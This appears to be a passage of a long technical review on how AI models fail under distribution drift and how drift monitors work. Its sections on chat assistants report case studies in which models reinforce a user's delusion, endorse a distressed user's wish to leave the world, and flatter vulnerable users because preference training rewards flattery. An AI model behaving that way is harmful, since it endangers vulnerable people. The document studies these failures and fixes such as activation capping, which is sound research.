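Developers and researchers often have a second language model grade the replies. OpenAI does this in its tests of emotional reliance and mental health, where the grader checks whether a reply breaks the written policy. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, then tried two other models in its place. The ranking of the assistants hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. This is good evidence that one assistant did better than another, but weaker evidence for any particular violation rate, because a strict grader and a lenient one can produce the same ranking.

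The team tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, some taken from real ChatGPT conversations and the rest rewritten from real ones. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Grok on general ability tests but broke the rules in 28.6% of the checks. Giving models more time to reason did not help either.

The researchers also collected 229 real conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine and a later one broke a rule. The newer models violated the code more often in these conversations than in their replies to opening messages. But the researchers had chosen conversations in which ChatGPT had already broken a rule, so the result doesn't show how often violations occur in ordinary conversations. Five turns is also short compared with the conversations that worried OpenAI.

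### What system cards of 2026 report

System cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of new models, show no steady improvement in long conversations in 2026. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become somewhat worse at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as Opus 4.8 did over several turns, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. In September, the company found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

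OpenAI's September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk scenarios, including those where the danger comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request. OpenAI does not single out long conversations.

Performing about as well as Mythos 5 is reassuring only if Mythos 5 did well. Older figures give some idea of the range. In tests on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged 56% of Claude Opus 4.1's responses appropriate, 78% of Sonnet 4.5's and 86% of Opus 4.5's. Anthropic also tests whether a model can correct course when it takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong. This is closer to the failure OpenAI described than a test that starts a new conversation.

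Anthropic largely dealt with the June problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before each conversation on its own website. Like Waymo's restrictions on where its cars may drive, this is much quicker than retraining. But other companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts, so the repair may not reach their users. The instructions may also have less effect in long conversations. *The Assistant Axis*, a study of how models slip out of character, cites earlier research which found that models depart from a character set by a system prompt within a few turns, because their attention to the prompt declines.

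### One instruction in several messages

Tasks with a correct answer can be scored without judging prose. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one of them, the task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals one fact per message. If the melting comes last, a model that answers one message too early will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12.

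The six tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The researchers ran 15 models, from a small Llama to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction. Another language model played the user. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39%. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording caused little of the loss.

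The team separated lost ability from lost reliability by looking at how scores varied over the ten runs of each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, a near-best case. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. If a model solves a maths problem in six runs and fails in four, its average score is 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The typical gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction was 50 points.

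Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lost reliability. That is true on their definitions, but those definitions set a low bar for ability. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, two successes in ten runs give a pass-or-fail task an aptitude of 100, so a model that dropped from ten successes to two would show no loss of aptitude. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. The result shows that models can still solve most of the problems some of the time.

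Making the models' replies less random did not fix this. With the randomness setting at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to about 3 points on complete instructions but stayed around 30 on split ones. A small early difference can change the rest of a conversation.

Length was not the cause either. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused most of the damage. The study therefore identifies a different way for a conversation to leave the training regime, one that can happen in the second message, and doesn't confirm OpenAI's statement about safeguards weakening over many messages. According to the conference version, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), the smaller experiment used only complicated instructions, so splitting simpler ones might do less damage. The main experiment, however, counted the best answer a model gave at any point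 in the conversation, which favoured the split version.

### Repeats on newer models

Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. The biggest gains were in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models. Average accuracy was 91.7% on complete instructions and 55.4% on split ones. Three of the newer models show how much depends on the task:

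| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% | 98% → 95% |
| Maths | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% | 98% → 56% |
| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% | 93% → 36% |
| Software tools | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% | 94% → 38% |

The overall loss of 40% looks as bad as in 2025, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues counted only the final reply, left out two of the milder tasks, and included two small older models. Five very different models also all scored 42% or 43% on the split database tasks, which suggests that something in those tasks may be holding scores down whichever model attempts them. It is more telling that the loss nearly disappeared in Python. Chen and colleagues think this may be due to recent work on coding assistants, which people correct and redirect over many messages.

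The study also tested what happens when users change their minds. In one problem, a user buying four bags suggests two, then decides to keep four. The bill is still $300, but a model that uses the rejected number will answer $150. Rejected suggestions lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 points, compared with 4.4 for a pair of clarifying questions that changed nothing. Rejected suggestions lowered accuracy by almost as much, 7.5 points, when the whole task was in a single message, so this weakness isn't limited to long conversations.

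### Why the pieces do harm

If old replies mislead a model, removing them should help. Laban and colleagues found a hint of this when they took conversations that split the facts across several messages and ended each with a message repeating them all. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, but the model scored 91% when given the same list of facts without the earlier conversation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the idea on five models. In finished conversations, they replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite its last one. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the instructions had lowered the average by about 0.186, so removing the old replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

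Removing the model's own words from the record had a small average effect but large effects in both directions. On the pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals were probably chance, since repeated runs did not always agree. But the effect clearly varied by task. Scores for using software tools rose by 0.223, while scores for code fell by 0.133, perhaps because a half-finished program is worth keeping. Because of this variation, the removal is a poor general remedy.

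Training on such conversations seems to work better. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to respond to split instructions as they already responded to complete ones. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. One would expect this if the original training hadn't covered split instructions and the new data did, but it doesn't show how the models would handle other kinds of messy conversation.

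Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models keep their ability but misjudge what the user wants. This is compatible with the data drift explanation, because training on complete instructions gives a model little practice at working out what a half-finished request is for.

### A direction for "being the Assistant"

Losing track of an instruction doesn't explain why an assistant would encourage a lonely user to give up on other people. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction in the space of these lists can correspond to a trait of the character the model is playing.

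To find this direction, the researchers wrote 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role, with five different role instructions. For each role, they averaged the activations over only the answers that actually expressed it. They also averaged the activations over answers that the model gave as its ordinary self. They subtracted the mean of the role averages from this ordinary average to get the Assistant Axis, v. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis an activation h lies, and high values mean that the model is acting as the usual Assistant.

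The subtraction would produce some direction whether or not it was meaningful, so the team also used a standard method that finds the direction in which the roles differ most from one another, without labels showing which character was the Assistant. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model (1 would mean identical directions).

Next, the researchers had other language models play ordinary users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed in their usual range while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Practical questions kept the models in that range. The messages that moved them most disclosed emotional pain, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

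The user's latest message mattered most. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The drift therefore looks more like a moment-to-moment response to the user than the gradual decline that the word "degrade" suggests. In one conversation, a run of practical questions brought Qwen back into its usual range. Conversations that go badly are often both long and emotional, so observers can easily attribute the effects of emotion to length. The two effects are not fully separable, though, because what a user writes at turn 15 depends on the previous 14 turns.

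### How movement along the axis relates to harm

To measure the link with harm, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an innocent question, recorded its position on the axis, and then asked it something harmful. They repeated this with 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful reply, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful replies than "angel" even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant.

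That experiment used assigned roles and harmful requests, so it is indirect evidence about people in distress. The paper's evidence about such people comes from case studies in which people or language models played the user. In one, the user became convinced they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. When the user said their family was worried, Qwen assured them that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

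The team then prevented the models from moving too far, using a method called activation capping. At several layers, it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest permitted projection and v has length 1. If τ is 10 and the projection is 7, the formula adds 3 units of v and brings the projection up to 10. If the projection is 12, nothing happens.

With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. However, this reduction was measured on prompts that deliberately told the model to play a harmful character, and nobody has a comparable figure for ordinary users. When the researchers replayed the case studies with capping, Qwen no longer reinforced the user's delusion, and Llama recognised the suicidal messages as signs of serious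 distress. These results are encouraging, but they come from a handful of conversations.

### The axis as an early warning

Position on the axis is promising as an alarm because a company can measure it for every reply, without labels and with very little extra computation. In the Llama case, it fell slowly over the conversation, before the worst reply. The paper does not report how much warning the signal gives on average or how many false alarms it would raise.

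An alarm for drift away from the Assistant would probably go off many times when nothing is wrong. For example, a novelist who asks for a rougher, more ironic narrator also moves the model away from the Assistant. The cap would make a bad alarm limit, because Lu and colleagues set it near the typical value for the model's ordinary replies, so many harmless replies would fall below it. False alarms matter less if the response is mild, such as capping the next reply, but paging a doctor for each one would be unworkable.

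The signal would miss other failures, because a model can stay fully in character as a helpful assistant and still answer a question that the user has withdrawn. Both lines of research tested Llama 3.3 70B. It stayed within its normal range in coding conversations, yet its score on Python tasks fell from 72 to 52 when Laban and colleagues split the instructions.

The alarm requires access to the model's activations. OpenAI or Anthropic could compute something similar for their own models, but a business that rents one of those models normally receives only text, as do parents and regulators. The three models in the study were also much weaker than the strongest available, and none used a reasoning mode, so somebody would have to find the axis again in each new system and check that it still predicts harm.

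People without access can still monitor the replies. For the failure OpenAI described, a good signal would be the share of replies to users who mention suicide that are appropriate, broken down by how far into the conversation the mention occurs. This measure would miss users who never state their intent clearly, and a person or model would still have to judge which replies are appropriate.

### The right skills and the wrong aim

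A system can fail outside its training conditions while keeping its skills. The standard example is an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how researchers trained a program by rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program still dodged the enemies expertly but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

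Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, since the program earned it only by reaching the coin. But "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" produced the same behaviour in every training level, a case of underspecification, and the program learned to get to the right-hand end. More varied training helped. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere.

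Some of the assistants' failures fit this pattern. The aims "answer the message in front of you" and "solve the user's problem" lead to the same reply when the instruction is complete, but to different replies when it arrives in pieces. The first aim would then produce premature answers. Likewise, supporting what users say usually helps them, but not when a user says that they have stopped talking to everyone else. Qwen's replies to such a user were fluent and warm, so it had not lost its skill at conversation.

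There are two good reasons to doubt the comparison. The first is that, with the split instructions, the same model often succeeded in one run and failed in the next. A program with a fixed but wrong goal should fail more consistently, as the CoinRun program mostly did when the coin was moved. The unreliability Laban and colleagues measured looks more like confusion about the task than competent pursuit of a different one.

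Flattery in emotional conversations may not be a case of goal misgeneralisation, which requires a correct training signal, because the signal for chat assistants may have been wrong. Companies train them partly on people's preferences between replies, and Huang and colleagues point out that flattery and claims of special understanding reliably win approval. If the training rewarded flattery, a model that flatters a vulnerable user is doing what it was trained to do, and the developers need to change the reward. Training on more varied conversations would not be enough, because flattery would earn approval in those too.

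Lu and colleagues' findings suggest another possibility, that the model has no single aim and shifts from one character to another in response to the user's messages. An experiment like the one with the coins could help decide between these explanations. Developers could train a model on well-judged replies in emotional conversations of up to 20 messages, then test it on conversations of 200. If it behaved well in the longer conversations, the original fault was probably a gap in the training data. If it still began to flatter the user, they would need to examine what the rest of its training had rewarded.

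## Monitors tested on drifting data: what they detect and what they miss

Each earlier case suggested a signal to watch, such as a control chart of sepsis alerts, official flu figures that arrive two weeks late, or the internal activity of a chat model. Researchers have also built monitors that work on many kinds of system. They tested these monitors on data whose drift they controlled, so they usually knew when the drift began and whether it did harm.

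### The limit on monitoring without labels

Suppose a monitor receives a model's inputs x₁, …, xₙ and its outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), but no labels. In world A nothing has changed. In world B the inputs still follow P(x), but the correct answers have changed, so Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x).

The model is the same with or without concept drift, so its outputs depend only on the inputs. Anything the monitor computes is therefore a function S(x₁, …, xₙ) of the inputs, possibly combined with random numbers of its own. Pure concept drift doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, so it doesn't change the distribution of S either. The monitor raises an alarm with the same probability whether or not the drift has occurred, which means its detection rate for pure concept drift equals its false alarm rate.

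This also applies to a monitor that uses the model's confidence, its internal activations or the output of a second model, because the inputs determine all of these. If every correct answer in a two-class task flipped overnight, a model's accuracy could fall from 98% to 2% while the monitor behaved exactly as before. The proof assumes that the correct answers don't influence later inputs, which may not hold in practice. For example, a patient whom a hospital wrongly sends home may come back, and the second visit is a new input.

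Labels can take a long time to arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, notes that a company may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and a lender 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repaid. Solozobov tested four label-free signals on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. Two of them used the population stability index, a common measure in finance:

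PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of old and new cases in range i. Many companies treat a value above 0.2 as drift. With only two ranges, the index gets to about 0.2 when one of them grows from 20% to 40% of cases.

When Solozobov altered the inputs, the index rose by up to 1.84 for the inputs and 0.92 for the model's scores. None of the four signals moved in any period when only the labels changed. The proof guarantees this second result, so it is more a check on the software than new evidence.

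To detect concept drift, then, a monitor needs labels or some added assumption about how the answers can change.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The most direct method compares a sample of recent inputs with a sample of familiar ones. This is hard for pictures, because even a small picture contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many statistical tests become weak in so many dimensions. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several three-step versions of this method.

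They began by compressing each picture into a short list of numbers. The best list turned out to be the classifier's own output, which for ten classes is ten probabilities. They then ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number in the list. The test statistic is

Z = the largest value of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)| over all z,

where F(z) is the share of a sample at or below z. The test turns Z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.

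The last step corrects for the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would together raise a false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so at least one of the ten p-values must be below 0.005 to raise an alarm.

Rabanser and colleagues altered sets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs by adding noise, rotating and shifting pictures, or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of changes they detected using the classifier's output. Its medium group also includes deliberately doctored pictures.

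| Recent pictures | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Changes that affected only some of the pictures were harder to detect. With 100 recent pictures, the method detected 64% of the changes that affected every picture and 25% of those that affected one in ten.

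The method also raises alarms over harmless drift. In one test, the familiar pictures showed 100 objects from one side and the new pictures showed them from the other. The monitor detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The monitor also raised an alarm over the original training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Many of the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set, which makes no practical difference to a classifier.

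These alarms are correct, because P(x) and Q(x) do differ, but the two distributions can differ in ways that don't affect the model's errors. Larger samples make this problem worse because the test detects smaller differences. With 100 pictures in each sample, a p-value below 0.005 requires a gap Z of about 0.24. With 10,000 it requires about 0.024, and with a million about 0.0024. A system that processes a lot of data could raise an alarm every day over differences that nobody would care about. Solozobov cites a study of supply chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant and none of the differences mattered in practice.

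Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. They train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old, select the inputs it most confidently classifies as new, and have people label those. If the original model does badly on them, the drift is probably harmful. This takes far fewer labels than labeling every new input, but the selected inputs may be harder than typical new ones, so the result can exaggerate the harm.

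### Betting that something has changed

A test like that examines one batch once. An operator who repeats a 5% test every day should expect a false alarm about every 20 days even if the data never change. A conformal test martingale instead accumulates evidence that the operator can check after every case. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes it as gambling against the hypothesis that the data have not changed.

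The monitor first gives each case a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error on it. It then ranks the newest case among all n cases so far:

pₙ = (G + θ·T) / n.

G is the number of cases with a higher score, T is the number with the same score (including the new case), and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A very strange case gets a p-value near 0.

If nothing has changed, the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The newest case is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from least to most strange, and its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were.

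An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. After each case, the capital is multiplied by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones, and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over all p-values from 0 to 1, the factor is exactly 1, so the game is fair as long as the data stay the same. A process like this capital, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is a martingale.

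The operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches some threshold c. Ville's inequality limits the chance that this ever happens by accident:

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops when the capital reaches c or after n cases, whichever comes first. The game is fair, so the expected capital at that point is still 1. The gambler holds at least c in the runs that reached c and at least 0 in the others, so 1 ≥ c · P(the capital reaches c within n cases). This holds for every n. With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the operator checks the capital after every case.

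Conformal p-values are useful here because they let the monitor reuse the same past data at every step without a statistical penalty, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines models that adapt while in use. The monitor tests scores that the model produces, so changes in the model can make the scores stop being exchangeable even if the data have not changed.

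### Fewer false alarms or a shorter delay

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. We can calculate the size of this trade-off for two hypothetical kinds of drift. After strong drift, p-values fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. After weak drift, p-values can still fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but small ones are more common and the average is 0.42. In both cases, the gambler has a capital of 1 when the drift begins and bets on small p-values.

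| Alarm threshold | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Delay after strong drift | Delay after weak drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 5% | 14 cases | 70 cases |
| 100 | at most 1% | 21 cases | 108 cases |
| 1,000 | at most 0.1% | 32 cases | 161 cases |

The capital grows exponentially after the drift begins, so the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 makes the false alarm limit fifty times stricter but only slightly more than doubles the delay. The delay depends more on the strength of the drift than on the threshold.

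Ville's inequality gives a threshold of 20 for a 5% false alarm rate, which is slightly higher than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) estimates by simulation that about 18.7 is enough in a test of this kind. In the example, the lower threshold would trigger the alarm less than one case sooner under strong drift and one or two cases sooner under weak drift.

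Detection takes much longer when the drift begins late. Repeated betting erodes capital even in a fair game, because a 40% loss followed by a 40% gain leaves only 84% of the original capital. After 100 ordinary cases, a gambler who always bet on small p-values would typically have about 1% of the capital left. With a threshold of 100, the delay in detecting strong drift would then double to about 42 cases. Vovk and colleagues reduce these losses by splitting the capital between the three bets, but they can't prevent them entirely.

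They therefore also tested two older procedures in a new form. CUSUM raises an alarm when the capital reaches c times its lowest earlier value, so losses before that low point don't matter. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the capital's growth since each earlier case. Both procedures guarantee that the average wait for the first false alarm is at least c cases, rather than limiting the chance of ever raising one. This may be the more useful guarantee for a system that runs for years.

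Vovk and colleagues tested all three procedures on models that predict wine quality. They trained each model on white wines and then switched to red ones without warning, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. With a neural network and a score based on the signed prediction error, the median delay was 55 wines for both the basic procedure with a threshold of 100 and CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000. It was 51 for Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of a million.

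The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of procedure. For another type of model, a random forest, the median delay under the basic procedure was 70 wines with the signed error and 222 with the absolute error. This is probably because the signed error shows when a model has started to err in one direction. For a third type, the median delay with the absolute error was 720 wines, and the monitor raised no alarm in at least a quarter of the runs.

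The fastest score, with a median delay of 29 wines, used no labels and measured only how far each wine's chemistry was from the nearest training example. It would have been just as fast if the models had predicted red wines perfectly, so it has the same problem with harmless drift as the method in *Failing Loudly*.

These delays are measured in labeled cases, and in the experiment each label arrived immediately. If a bank learns about fraud 90 days after it happens, a monitor based on prediction errors starts 90 days late.

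### Adapting to harmless drift

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the p-values so that the monitor can adapt to mild covariate shift. They weight each old case in proportion to Q(x)/P(x), which is how common its input is now compared with before.

In an invented example, a hospital has 100 past patients, 80 young and 20 old, and its model makes larger errors on the old ones. The population then shifts to 80% old. An old patient arrives, and the model's error is typical for that group, larger than its error on every young patient and on half the old ones. Ten of the 100 past patients had larger errors, so the ordinary p-value is about 0.10, and a run of such patients would soon raise an alarm. Weighting the past patients to match the new population counts each old patient 4 times and each young one a quarter of a time. The total is still 100, but the ten patients with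 larger errors now count as 40, so the p-value rises to 0.40 and the monitor no longer treats the new patient as unusual.

WATCH learns the weights while it runs, by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old. It also runs a second martingale that tracks only the inputs. When the second martingale detects a change, the main monitor starts to adapt. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for the weights to correct. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the second martingale detects no change, the cause is probably concept drift.

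Prinster and colleagues compared an ordinary martingale with a weighted one on data from a medical spending survey, with a harmless shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. On photographs with altered brightness, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, when more than half the pictures were still normal. The weighted one raised an alarm only at the most severe level, when 30% of the pictures were normal.

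Adapting cost almost nothing in speed. When the researchers introduced harmful concept drift, the delays were as follows, in cases.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Test that tracks the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The last column shows an earlier method that raises an alarm only on strong evidence that the error rate itself has risen. The comparison somewhat favors the martingales, because any change in the pattern of errors can set them off, and such a change is easier to establish than a rise in the error rate. The gap was also much smaller under the looser guarantee about the average wait. Under that guarantee, the weighted martingale took 156 cases on the bicycle data and the error-tracking method took 154.

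WATCH's main weakness is that it needs a label for every case it scores. Its diagnosis would also mislead when both kinds of drift occur together, as they may have in hospitals in spring 2020. Both martingales would rise, and the operator would conclude that the patients were unfamiliar but miss that the meaning of a fever had also changed. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption the theory needs about how a shift may depend on past data. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and report that the experiments are unaffected.

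### Disagreement between models

An operator without labels can look for signs that the model has become less reliable, rather than for any change in its inputs. One possible sign is disagreement among models that fit the training data equally well. Because of underspecification, these models tend to agree on familiar cases but can differ on unfamiliar ones.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called D3M. D3M trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The network's ordinary prediction comes from the average of that range, and random draws from the range act as alternative models.

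The monitor is calibrated on many batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, it draws many sets of alternative predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the ordinary predictions. In use, it does the same with a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the result is above, say, the 90th percentile of the rates recorded for the familiar batches. It requires no training data after release, which helps when those data are medical records.

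The method assumes that the correct answers have not changed, so it excludes concept drift. Nguyen and colleagues state that rising disagreement is equivalent to falling accuracy when disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε) between the old data and the new. Here κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new data, and ε is a small error rate on familiar data.

Real drift can't meet that condition. The probability of any set of cases can rise by no more than the total variation distance. The cases on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ, which is less than 2(κ + ε). The other half of the claim is sound. If accuracy falls and the correct answers stay the same, a perfect model would disagree with the deployed one more than before. Harm therefore implies more disagreement with at least one good alternative, but disagreement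 can also rise without harm, so whether D3M's alarms track real harm has to be tested experimentally.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case in which their monitor fails no matter how many samples it has. If the alternatives disagree with the model more on familiar data than on the new data, harmful drift does not raise the maximum disagreement, and the detection rate is about as low as the false alarm rate. They recommend training the original model well, which leaves less room for disagreement on familiar data.

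D3M was tested on three datasets where models are known to get worse: heart patients from different hospitals, a newer collection of photographs made to resemble an old one, and slides of tumour tissue from a new hospital. The table gives detection rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs at a false alarm level of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that must keep the training data and retrain a model during each check.

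| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart disease | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Photographs | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tumour slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Tumour slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M did well on the tumour slides, where accuracy can collapse at a new hospital. Its results for heart disease were erratic. The detection rate fell when the batch grew from 10 to 20 patients, and at 50 patients its standard deviation across runs was 33 percentage points.

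Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on records from later half-years. Its accuracy hardly changed, and the monitor D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more false alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older patients, its accuracy dropped and D3M detected the change.

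The 10% false alarm level applies to each batch, so changing the batch size is another way to trade false alarms against delay. For the photographs, if batches are independent, D3M would raise an alarm after about 25 new pictures on average with batches of 10, and after about 68 with batches of 50. But over 1,000 familiar pictures, batches of 10 would produce about ten false alarms and batches of 50 about two.

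The alternatives in D3M also share everything except the last layer. If the earlier layers miss something important about a new input, all the alternatives miss it, and they may agree on a wrong answer.

### A few labels and many predictions

When labels are expensive but obtainable, an operator can label a small random sample and let another model estimate the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the labelled sample to correct the estimates.

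Suppose a second model guesses the correct answers for 10,000 unlabelled cases, and by its guesses the deployed model is wrong 4% of the time. On another 200 cases, people supply the true labels. The deployed model is wrong on 18 of these, or 9%, but by the second model's guesses it is wrong on only 10, or 5%. The guesses have therefore understated the error by 4 points, and the corrected estimate is

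4% + (9% − 5%) = 8%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the guesses are, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the same stream. Good guesses also make the estimate more precise than the 200 labels alone would. If the 10 predicted errors are all among the 18 real ones, the standard error falls from 2.0 points to 1.4, and matching that with labels alone would take about 420 of them. If the predicted errors had nothing to do with the real ones, the standard error would rise to 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the guessed terms by a factor η. They keep updating η from earlier data, based on how well the guesses have matched the labels, and when it is 0 the method ignores the guesses.

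At each step, the monitor averages these estimates since release and calculates a lower limit on the true average error. It raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the original error plus a tolerance. The limit is valid at every step simultaneously, so the operator can check it after each one without increasing the chance of a false alarm. Because people supply real labels, the method can detect concept drift.

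In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the pictures an image classifier received. Each step supplied one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones. The true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the labelled pictures raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

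Another experiment tested monitoring on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered exam-style questions. From step 200, the questions included some that were too hard for the model. Its average error crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used labels alone.

The guesses shortened the delay by about a fifth for the pictures and an eighth for the questions. In further tests on the questions, better guesses shortened it more. The average alarm came at step 509 with guesses from a small model and at step 450 with guesses from GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1 instead of adjusted, the small model's guesses barely shortened the delay, and the alarm came at step 528.

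These delays are hard to carry over to a real system for two reasons. The design allows a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The monitor also tracks the average error since release, so a long good record hides a recent decline. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for 1,000 steps, then 15%, with an alarm limit of 10%. The running average does not pass 10% for another 1,000 steps, and no statistical method can raise a justified alarm before that.

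The random-sample requirement is also easy to break. A hospital that reviews only the patients who triggered an alert would learn nothing about the patients the alert missed.

### A changed population or a broken pipeline

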